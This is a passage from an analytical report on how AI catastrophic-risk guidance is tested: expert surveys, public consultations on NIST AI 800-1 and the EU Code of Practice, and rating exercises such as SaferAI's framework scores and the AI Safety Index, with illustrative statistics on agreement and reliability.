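Thirteen months later, in February 2026, Berkeley published a separate profile for agents. Five of its six authors had worked on version 1.1. The profile defines six levels of autonomy, from direct human control to the user only observing, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Systems at the top two levels need stronger oversight, including emergency shutdown and comprehensive activity logs. The profile acknowledges that methods for measuring deceptive behaviour and long-term harm remain underdeveloped, so its publication doesn't mean that the science had caught up. But companies were already deploying agents, and incomplete guidance may be better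 than none.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), whose author promotes a competing set of controls, argues that the agent profile identifies real risks but that its controls are not specific enough to contain them. None of the seven 2025 criteria would have prompted a reviewer to raise this objection about effectiveness.

Another way to handle uneven knowledge is to publish everything and mark how mature each part is. A companion to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which draws on input from leading developers as well as research, lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They include least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), interruptibility and human oversight. Some of the principles are better established and easier to implement, while others, especially those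 concerning systems of many agents, are still being researched. Labels like these are more informative than a single verdict on the whole document, although "established" seems to refer more to common practice than to proven effectiveness.

### Surveys about the measures themselves

Researchers can also ask experts about the measures a document recommends instead of the document itself. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, and 51 (55.4%) responded. Respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

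A majority of the experts agreed with 49 of the 50 statements, and the average rating was 1.39. Ninety-eight percent supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The least popular proposals were that companies notify each other before releasing powerful models, which averaged 0.4, and that they avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing one, which averaged 0.6.

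Respondents from AI companies were the most favourable, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. This is some evidence that the measures are feasible, because company staff would have to carry them out. But Schuett and colleagues took some of the statements from what companies were already doing or planning, so these respondents were partly approving their own employers' practices.

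The survey was about what companies *should* do, which is not quite the same as what works. Someone might support outside audits because they make companies accountable, yet doubt that audits would prevent a catastrophe.

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk drawn from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, dangers to public safety such as biological or nuclear ones, and harmful bias. The Berkeley form had no such question. Uuk and colleagues approached 303 specialists in AI safety and these risk areas, and 76 (25%) replied.

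Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most agreement, at 70–91% depending on the risk. Agreement was 70–86% for risk assessment before release and 62–87% for third-party audits. Nearly two-thirds of respondents included audits among the ten measures they thought would work best together. Thresholds for intolerable risk had 51–78% agreement. They resemble the Berkeley instruction on risk tolerance, except that an outside body would set the threshold and the company would have to stop immediately after crossing it.

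Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This separated respondents' views of the measures from their doubts about enforcement. But most catastrophic-risk guidance is voluntary and companies may follow it badly, so the results are closer to a best case than a forecast. They also show how many experts expect a reduction in risk, not how large it would be. Everyone might agree that one measure would lower a risk by 2%, while only half believed that another would lower it by 50%.

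Both surveys predate the widespread use of capable agents. The larger survey by Saeri and colleagues, with 272 experts, was about the risks rather than the measures against them.

### Does agreement show that a measure works?

High agreement would be good evidence if the experts were representative, had reached their views independently, and had the same measure in mind. There are problems with all three conditions.

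Both research teams chose whom to invite. Schuett and colleagues say their list was probably biased towards experts they knew, and that it leaned strongly towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. They suggest that future surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, people from industry made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of those who answered. That was six people, a very small group from which to learn whether companies could make the measures work.

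Non-response also matters more in the later survey. If 80% of its 76 respondents agreed with a measure, the share among all 303 invited experts could range from 20% to 95%, depending on the views of those who did not respond. In the earlier survey, 50 of 51 respondents supported audits, so at least 54% of the 92 invited experts did, even if everyone who did not respond was opposed.

The surveys are not independent of the guidance either. The Berkeley profile thanks Schuett, Uuk and three of their co-authors in its acknowledgements, and Noemi Dreksler worked on both surveys. Uuk and colleagues cite the profile as a source for ten of the 27 measures they tested, and cite work by Schuett and colleagues for more than half. This overlap is not improper in a small field, but if the next edition of the profile cited the 2024 survey to support its recommendations, part of that support would come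 from the profile itself.

The way Uuk and colleagues selected measures also made high approval likely. They looked for measures that could plausibly lower risk, and also considered whether experts had recommended them for similar risks before. They then refined an earlier list of 37 measures using ratings from 15 workshop participants. This is a good way to find promising measures, but weak ones had little chance of reaching the survey. A stricter test would include plausible measures that have failed in other industries. If experts endorsed those just as strongly, their approval would be weak evidence that a measure works.

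Even a large and representative group can be wrong together. Experts who read the same papers and attend the same workshops will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that n experts each estimate how much a measure would reduce risk, and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Averaging the estimates then removes only as much random error as averaging this number of independent ones:

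n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the judgments of 51 experts have a correlation of 0.2, they are worth about as much as those of 4.6 independent experts. Inviting 1,000 experts would raise that number only to about 5. This can happen even if every expert is careful. The correlation of 0.2 is illustrative, since the true figure for AI experts is unknown.

Agreement may also depend on vague wording. Respondents to the 2023 survey took a median of 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement. That is enough time to decide that risk assessment is a good idea, but not to consider who should do it, what it should cover and which result should stop a release. Two experts who both support risk assessment might reject each other's version of it. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording increased agreement, and the ratings are consistent with this. "Safety restrictions" in general scored 1.8,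 while particular ways of releasing models, such as in stages or only through a controlled interface, scored 1.2 or 1.3.

A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any statement, although the examples given included NIST's own AI framework. Schuett and colleagues think many of them were unfamiliar with such frameworks. Yet the Berkeley form of 2022 required reviewers to judge whether the guidance was compatible with enterprise risk management. An AI safety expert may be the wrong person to answer that, and a corporate risk manager may be the wrong person to judge a test for dangerous capabilities. A review is more informative if readers can see which kind of expert answered which question.

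### What expert review does well

Expert review is quick and cheap, and it can catch mistakes before anyone acts on them. A specialist may notice within minutes that an instruction contradicts a regulation, relies on a test that doesn't exist or omits an important danger. Respondents to the 2023 survey suggested 50 practices to add to the original 50. Some were only variations, but a list of gaps is useful even if experts can't predict which measures will work.

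Schuett and colleagues also defend the broad agreement they found as "a feature, not a bug", arguing that it identifies practices with enough support for people to start working out the details. This is a fair argument for using such surveys to decide what to develop next, but a poor one for treating the results as proof.

Experts' reasons may be more valuable than their votes. Uuk and colleagues collected about 120 pages of comments. Supporters of incident reporting pointed to its success in aviation. On audits, respondents warned that standard methods are lacking and said that auditors need to be independent. Several said that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own models, because they want to release them. Other researchers can investigate these claims, but they can't do much with the fact that 91% of respondents agreed. For instance, they can compare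 companies' assessments with outsiders' assessments of the same models.

Disagreement can also be more informative than agreement. Imagine that experts endorse 95% of the measures that work, but also 80% of the plausible ones that don't. If a measure starts with a 50% chance of working, Bayes' rule raises that to only 54% when the experts endorse it:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54

If they reject it, the chance falls to 20%:

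0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20

The percentages are invented, but the same pattern will always appear when experts endorse nearly everything and their judgments are better than chance. This pattern gives authors a strong reason to publish reviewers' objections with the guidance.

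## What does public consultation on draft guidance test?

In a public consultation, authors publish a draft and anyone can comment, including the companies that would have to follow it and groups that represent people it should protect. In expert review, by contrast, the authors choose whose objections they will hear. After a consultation, the authors revise the text and may consult again. The drafts and many of the comments are public, so outsiders can check what changed.

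NIST's public consultation on the misuse of AI models and the one that produced the EU's Code of Practice ran in 2024 and 2025.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

NIST published the first draft of the American text, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), in July 2024. A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten public safety, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The draft is voluntary guidance with seven objectives, which range from anticipating misuse before a model exists to disclosing how the company manages the risk of misuse. For each objective, it lists practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and documents that would show a company had done so.

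Comments on the first draft closed on 9 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. In January 2025 NIST released a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and took comments on it until 15 March.

NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, credits feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society, and lists five main changes. NIST added an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk and two more on chemical-biological and cyber misuse. It put more weight on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. It adapted the guidelines to open models, which anyone can download, and wrote new material for organisations other than developers. The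 announcement doesn't link the changes to specific comments, so a revision that resembles someone's request may have had another cause.

### From comment to revised text

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, asked NIST to be more candid about untested advice. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) recommended that NIST give technical guidance for every practice and label a practice "aspirational" where no such guidance existed. NIST had already used that word in the first draft, but to describe each objective as "an aspirational outcome". In the second draft, NIST called an objective "a target outcome" and acknowledged in a footnote that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully given the state of the science.

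So NIST accepted the point in general but didn't take the more useful step of labeling individual practices. For example, both drafts recommend that developers establish evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, but several pages earlier they say that good techniques for testing safeguards under real-world conditions are scarce. A label on that recommendation would have warned readers that it may be impossible to follow. Instead, NIST changed "reliable evidence" to "evidence", which makes the recommendation easier to meet but less protective.

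The first draft told companies to define a risk threshold for each way someone might misuse a model, and to widen access only when the risk was within their tolerance. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, objected that estimates of risk are still too unreliable to determine such decisions. They preferred capability thresholds, which specify the capabilities at which a company needs stronger safeguards. Risk thresholds would help a company decide where to set its capability thresholds, and would otherwise be one of several inputs to its decisions.

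RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* asked for more specific recommendations on thresholds. In a joint submission, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the research institute Data & Society asked for clearer guidance on how companies should calculate a reasonable risk tolerance, and for more openness about how they do it.

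NIST removed the practice. In the second draft, it instead advises companies to match the capabilities they expect a model to have with suitable safeguards. This is close to half of what Schuett and colleagues proposed. It links safeguards to capabilities, but NIST doesn't ask companies to set in advance the capability level at which they must act. The draft still includes risk tolerance as something to consider and document.

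Other edits weakened the limit further. Under the first draft, a company with inadequate safeguards was to consider modifying, delaying or canceling a release. The second draft omits canceling. The first draft also recommended a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the company's tolerance, so a company that tolerated a 1% risk might release only models it estimated at 0.5% or less. In the second draft, the margin is between the estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world, which allows for error in the estimate but sets no maximum risk.

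Schuett and colleagues also asked NIST to recommend that developers validate their evaluations and risk estimates. They noted that a model might do well on a test about weapons because it had memorised the answers. The first draft recommended only forecasting a model's capabilities and later measuring them. The second is stronger because it suggests that companies compare past risk assessments with the actual impact of similar models already in use, and calibrate their tests accordingly. If companies made and published these comparisons, they would produce evidence of predictive validity, but only for harms common enough to observe.

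The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemics and biological weapons, wanted the guidance to cover large models trained on biological data. Its *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) gave the example of ESM3, a family of protein models whose largest member has 98 billion parameters. Evaluators can often recognise a dangerous answer from a chatbot, but it may be impossible to tell whether a protein sequence is dangerous without making it in a laboratory, and a test might create a new hazard. The center therefore recommended safe substitutes, such as checking whether a model can help design a harmless pathogen.

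NIST added a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse, but did not extend the guidance to these models by name. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security repeated the request in its second submission, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It also repeated a warning that the guidance could do harm, because developers who felt pressed to prove that a test had revealed a real danger might carry out more hazardous experiments. A specialist in laboratory safety is well placed to notice that kind of side effect.

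It had also asked NIST either to cover accidental misuse or to exclude it clearly. NIST excluded accidental harm in a footnote, but a sentence in the new appendix suggests that organisations may consider unintentional harm by researchers. MIRI, a research institute concerned with losing control of AI, noted in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) the need for future guidance on accidents and on models whose goals differ from their developers' intentions. Consultation did not widen the scope of AI 800-1, which is its most important feature for readers worried about those dangers.

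The first draft excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination by name. CDT and Data & Society argued that leaving them out would signal that misuse against marginalised groups mattered less. They also argued that these problems are inseparable from the misuse the draft did cover, since fake sexual images disproportionately target women. The second draft still doesn't address these problems, and no longer names them in its statement of scope. CDT's next submission, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, accepted that one document could not cover every risk.

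The table shows what happened to some smaller requests. Two of the submitters are not yet introduced. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, commented on open models and the division of responsibility. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, submitted *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*.

| Request | Who made it | Second draft |
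|---|---|---|
| Give roles to organisations other than developers | SIIA, AI Alliance | Adopted: a new section covers eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
| Arrange the objectives by stages of a model's life | IAPS | Partly: a diagram does this, but the seven objectives remain |
| Add physical security to cybersecurity | Schuett and colleagues | Adopted among the planning recommendations |
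| Require a safety case, a structured argument that a release is safe enough | Schuett and colleagues | Not as such, though companies should explain why their safeguards are adequate |
| Adapt monitoring after release to AI agents | Schuett and colleagues | No such advice in the monitoring practices |

Industry and civil society had both asked for wider responsibility, and NIST adopted the request. This was easy because it meant adding material without choosing between the two groups. The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, and CDT called the new draft "a marked improvement". Such satisfaction is a good sign that commenters will accept the guidance, but it mostly reflects whether they think NIST listened.

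### Still a draft

The second consultation did not lead quickly to a final text. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert still listed AI 800-1 as in consultation and recorded no event after comments closed that March. NIST's page listed no later version in March 2026.

NIST has continued to consult on other documents. More than 400 people joined a workshop on responding to AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and NIST plans to revise its general incident response guide as a result. NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, including agents, in November and gave the public until 18 December to comment.

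The broader AI Risk Management Framework is also due for revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. No draft had appeared by April 2026, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unsigned online guide. A change of political priorities prompted this revision, rather than a finding about which parts of the framework work.

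Such a finding would require the evaluation that NIST promised when it published the framework in 2023. It said it would work with the AI community to look for ways to measure improvements in how trustworthy AI systems are. That is more ambitious than counting users, but NIST gave no method or date. Meanwhile, it encouraged organisations to judge for themselves whether the framework had improved their ability to manage risk. Its only deadline, 2028, is for a review of the framework's content and usefulness with formal input from the community. That review will be another consultation if it consists mainly of asking users for their opinions.

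### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's process was larger and faster. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups that drafted the Code, and over 1,000 stakeholders took part, including model providers, smaller companies, academics and civil-society groups. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed on 10 July 2025. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft.

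The safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. One of its most disputed provisions was the list of "systemic" (large-scale) risks that these providers must always assess. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination with cyber offence, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The second draft narrowed this to illegal discrimination. In the third, the experts moved discrimination to a separate list of risks that companies could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made protection of fundamental rights optional.

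The final text is a compromise. It does not put discrimination back on the compulsory list, but it requires companies to look for other systemic risks and to consider risks to fundamental rights in that search.

This is the same dispute that CDT and Data & Society had with NIST, and more evidence would settle only part of it. Researchers can estimate how often models discriminate and how many people this affects. Whether a document about catastrophes should cover that harm also depends on what its authors want to protect people from. Consultation suits this question because the people affected have a claim to be heard even if they know nothing about AI.

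### What the adequacy assessment examined

NIST can decide for itself when a voluntary guide is finished, but the EU's Code had to pass a legal check. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the European Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 concerns technical documentation, information for other companies and copyright. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the Board confirmed that the Code was adequate.

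This is a check of content validity, as described earlier, with the law defining what the Code should contain. A chapter with no measure on cybersecurity would have failed, but one with a weak measure might have passed, depending on how strictly the assessors read the duty. The check did not require anyone to show that companies following the Code would have fewer or less severe incidents. Nobody could have shown this in August 2025, because no company had yet worked under the final text.

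Under the same article of the Act, the Office and the Board must regularly evaluate whether participants achieve a code's objectives, and codes should include performance indicators where appropriate. How much these evaluations reveal about risk depends on the indicators. For example, the share of attacks that companies' safeguards stop in independent tests would come closer to measuring effectiveness than the number of risk reports that companies submit on time, which would measure compliance.

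Supervision has only just begun. Companies' answers to the AI Office's first formal requests, sent in August 2026, could show whether they do what they promised. The answers might also show that companies interpret the same measure very differently, a problem that the more than 1,000 consultation participants could easily have missed before companies began applying the text.

### Complaints from both sides

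Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code.

In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the organisers favoured industry by giving model providers dedicated workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while other participants had far less access.

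The American commenters were similarly split. SIIA feared that readers would expect developers to reduce the possibility of harm to zero, which no developer could do, especially one that lets anyone download its model. It also warned that public reports about safeguards could help attackers and expose companies to lawsuits. SIIA had another reason to care about the document's wording, even though the document was voluntary, because Colorado had already built NIST guidance into its AI law. CDT and Data & Society wanted companies to disclose more, including how uncertain their tests were.

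When two sides criticize a draft, both may be correct, because they may be complaining about different provisions. A code can impose paperwork that achieves nothing and also omit a safeguard that would have helped. Criticism from both sides therefore doesn't show that the text is about right.

### What commenters can find

People who must apply a text are good at finding places where they can't tell what it means. Schuett and colleagues noticed that NIST seemed to use "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" interchangeably, without defining either, and in one place applied "threshold" to the risk of theft. They also pointed out that developers might not know whether the guidance applied to them. At least 180 published models met the technical parts of the definition, by their estimate, but few if any posed serious risks. (Commenters notice smaller things too. The Johns Hopkins center pointed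 out that two sections of the first draft both began on a page numbered 1. They still do in the second.)

Commenters also know about costs and legal conflicts. A company can report how many staff a measure would need, and a lawyer can see where it contradicts a duty to protect personal data. Commenters can point out omissions just as easily, provided that someone with the relevant knowledge takes part. These comments give writers evidence about usability or coverage that they would struggle to get by rereading their own work.

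Consultation is less useful for testing effectiveness, because commenters usually don't know whether a measure would work either. For example, the final EU Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model. Security teams can say whether they could write the first report in that time, but they can't say from experience whether five days is soon enough to stop thieves from causing a catastrophe with a stolen model, because no such theft has happened.

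A consultation can still raise the right question. In its second submission, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked how developers would know which safeguards reduce risk. It suggested extending existing "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people perform a task, by adding groups of participants who use versions of the same model with different safeguards.

Suppose 10% of novices complete a harmless laboratory task without the model, 30% complete it with an unprotected version, and 12% complete it with a protected one. The unprotected model adds 20 percentage points and the protected one adds two, so the safeguards remove 90% of the uplift. The numbers are invented, and real attackers might be more persistent than volunteers. But this experiment would give NIST an estimate of how well a recommended measure works, which public comments could not provide.

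### Who comments, and why

NIST heard from more than 70 experts and the EU from more than 1,000 stakeholders, but neither group was a sample of the people a catastrophe would affect. Commenting takes time and expertise. A large developer can assign lawyers and engineers to each draft, while a small charity may have one person covering every AI law in Europe. A two-week deadline makes this difference matter more. NIST acknowledges in its list of challenges that information about biological and chemical weapons is often secret, so some of the most knowledgeable people can't comment openly.

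The participants are also not independent of each other or of the process. SIIA urged NIST to work with a task force of its AI consortium, and Jonas Schuett, the first author of the GovAI submission, belonged to it. CDT and Data & Society were also consortium members. Schuett had also led the 2023 survey of expert opinion on safety practices, so the overlap among expert reviewers extends to public consultation.

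Respondents also have interests. Companies know most about what a measure would cost, but they gain if regulators overestimate it. Researchers have subtler incentives. Schuett and colleagues recommended definitions from GovAI's own recent papers, and a center for biological security asked for more on biology. They may well be right, since people tend to study what they think is important. A consultation gives the guidance's drafters few ways to check such claims. The drafters could ask companies for staff hours and test results instead of general statements about burden, or have companies try the measure before it becomes final.

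### Compromise and legitimacy

When commenters disagree, authors often choose a position between them. Suppose 20 weeks of testing would catch nearly all of a model's dangerous faults, but nobody knows this. Companies propose four weeks and safety groups propose 24. A compromise at the midpoint, 14 weeks, would be six weeks too short. The midpoint is correct only if both sides are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. Commenters who expect a compromise also have a reason to exaggerate, and the result then depends on who exaggerates more.

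The best defence of consultation is that voluntary guidance can reduce risk only if companies adopt it. Suppose ten companies contribute equally to a risk. A strict measure would halve each company's share, but only two companies adopt it, so the total risk falls by 10%. A compromise cuts each share by only 20%, but nine companies adopt it, so the total falls by 18%. Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code shows that companies do sometimes opt out. Companies may also follow the text more faithfully if they believe they had a fair hearing.

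This is a strong argument for consulting, but it depends on the milder measure remaining effective. If the concessions reduce its effect from 20% to 1%, total risk falls by less than 1% even if nine companies adopt it. The companies that don't adopt it may also be the most dangerous. Authors who weaken a measure to gain support therefore need an estimate of how much protection they are giving up, and the comments rarely contain one.

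## What is learned by applying guidance to existing models and companies?

Comments on draft guidance are mostly predictions about how it will work. Researchers can replace some of them with observations by applying the guidance to existing models and companies.

### The Berkeley test of 2023

In 2023, Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley applied their profile, which they had developed through workshops and public drafts, to four leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They took the nine steps they considered the minimum for developers, including setting risk-tolerance thresholds, and rated how fully each developer had fulfilled them for its model. Each of the 36 ratings was high, medium or low, or "unclear" if they found too little information.

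Some of the nine steps are much easier for outsiders to observe than others. One step is to report a model's risks to users, regulators and others. A company can do this by publishing a model card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and limits and gives outsiders evidence that the company reported. Another step is to check all the others before each major decision to proceed, which happens in internal meetings. If a company publishes nothing about these checks, outsiders can't tell whether it did them carefully or never did them.

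Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their test was limited because they used only public information and applied the guidance to finished models, whereas developers would apply it during development. A developer in the middle of a project has to choose a threshold, defend it to colleagues who want to release the model, and perhaps pay for more tests, while an outsider only has to look for a threshold afterwards. The test therefore revealed little about how expensive or difficult the guidance is to follow.

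It was also a weak test of clarity, because the raters had written the guidance. For example, one of the nine steps is to implement controls "as appropriate", and a developer would have to guess what the raters meant by that.

The team claimed only that the exercise could help illustrate what the steps mean for real systems. This is useful because a developer can learn more from seeing why a real model was rated "low" than from rereading the instruction. The team repeated the test on newer models for version 1.1 of the profile, in which Barrett and colleagues list the results as a separate document.

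### Sixty-five criteria and twelve companies

SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management, carried out a larger exercise. It released ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The full study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, followed in December, and the researchers later revised it.

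They scored only the companies' frontier safety frameworks. An earlier edition, in 2024, covered all public documents, which could favour large companies that publish a lot. A research paper may also describe an experiment the company has since dropped, while a framework is a commitment to continuing practice.

The criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They come from a risk management framework that some of the same researchers had proposed earlier in 2025, so this team was also applying its own guidance. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (reducing the risks), and governance. Within each group, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be.

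For each criterion, a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means partial implementation with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. A company that says it "may consider" an action scores lower than one that says it "will" take it.

One criterion requires independent experts to review a company's risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, such as the stages by which someone might use it to make a biological weapon. The experts must be accountable for their opinions on the final versions. A company without outside reviewers should justify relying on its own staff.

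Amazon's framework promises to partner with governments, specialists and other companies on "threat modeling". The researchers gave this 25% because Amazon would have outsiders contribute to the risk models but did not describe how those outsiders would validate them. Anthropic, G42 (a United Arab Emirates company) and xAI each received 50%, the highest score given.

This criterion counts for 20% of the score for risk modelling, which counts for 40% of risk identification, which counts for 25% of the total:

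0.20 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.02

It is therefore worth 2% of the total. Full marks would have raised Amazon's overall score of 18% by only 1.5 points.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best framework on every criterion. The ceiling was 54%, which suggests that companies could promise much more than they do. It is weaker evidence that they could keep those promises, because it combines the best passages from twelve documents. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best passage came from a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in capability. The leaders may be able to learn from the others, or ambitious promises may be easier for companies that face less pressure to keep them.

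### How much do the scores depend on the scorers?

Companies' scores varied widely on some criteria, such as security measures against model theft, where they ran from 0% to 74%. On other criteria, every company scored the same. All twelve scored zero, for example, for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. This could be a serious gap across the industry, or companies may make such promises in contracts instead of frameworks.

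Small differences in the totals mean little. Anthropic leads OpenAI by a single point, and owes that lead to governance, where it scored 49% against OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, with the rest split evenly, OpenAI would come first. Without governance, G42 would fall from third place to fifth. (SaferAI discloses that it helped with the writing of G42's framework.)

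*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also gives inconsistent figures. The peer ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is 39% in the summary, 30% in an appendix and 28% in the discussion, and the overall ceiling falls with it, from 54% to 51%. These discrepancies are probably left over from revision, and they don't affect the finding that most frameworks score badly. But they are larger than the one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind, so it would be unwise to give that gap much weight.

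### The AI Safety Index

A second set of scores helps to show which results depend on the scoring method. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Besides frameworks, the index covers topics such as safety benchmark results, whistleblower protection, military use and lobbying.

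The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

Five companies appear in both exercises:

| Company | SaferAI, framework score | Future of Life Institute, grade for frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall grade |
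|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two rankings agree on nine of the ten possible pairs of companies, differing only on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI noticed the same reversal when it compared its results with the index's previous edition, which covered eight companies and was announced on 2 December in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). SaferAI attributes the reversal to Meta's framework having more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Broader assessments also give credit for things outside the framework, such as safety research.

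This agreement is less impressive than it looks. For its grades on frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. If SaferAI had missed or misread a passage, both results could contain the mistake. The documents also differed in some cases. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and the index criticises that change. (SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026.)

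The scores themselves are harder to compare than the rankings. SaferAI gave Anthropic's safety framework a third of the available marks, which looks like a clear failure, while the institute's reviewers gave it a B-, which looks respectable. SaferAI measured the frameworks against an ideal that it calls aspirational. The institute's reviewers also had absolute standards, but decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. Neither score alone shows whether Anthropic's framework is adequate.

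Both exercises also reward disclosure. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and they received the five highest overall grades. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and taking part is one of the indicators. xAI answered the survey for every earlier edition but not in 2026, when its grade fell from D to F. The published grades don't show how much of that fall is due to worse practice and how much to missing information.

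The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It does not grade companies' spending on protecting models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. SaferAI did score security commitments. Amazon came first with nearly three pages of description, and a company with better security but a shorter document would have scored lower.

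The institute tries to correct for one source of bias by giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese law along with the evidence, because Chinese companies work under binding national rules and publish fewer policies of their own. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, but both earned a D- for frameworks, largely as credit for the rules they operate under. Under SaferAI's method, a company without a framework has nothing to score.

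### Would two raters agree?

To test the reliability of such ratings, suppose that two people separately check whether a company has fulfilled each of 100 steps, with these results:

| | Second rater: fulfilled | Second rater: unfulfilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: fulfilled | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First rater: unfulfilled | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 75 of the 100 steps. Since the first rater marks 75% of steps as fulfilled and the second marks 70%, the agreement expected by chance is

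0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

Cohen's kappa is therefore

(0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

The raters achieve little more than a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. Yet their totals, 75 and 70, are close, so an overall score can look stable even when raters disagree about a quarter of the steps. This disagreement matters most to the company, which needs to know which steps to fix. The two raters agree on only 15 of the 40 steps that at least one of them marked as unfulfilled.

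None of the three teams reports such a figure in its account of how it rated companies. Barrett and colleagues do not mention a second, independent set of ratings. The Future of Life Institute had several reviewers, but their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't calculate how closely they agreed.

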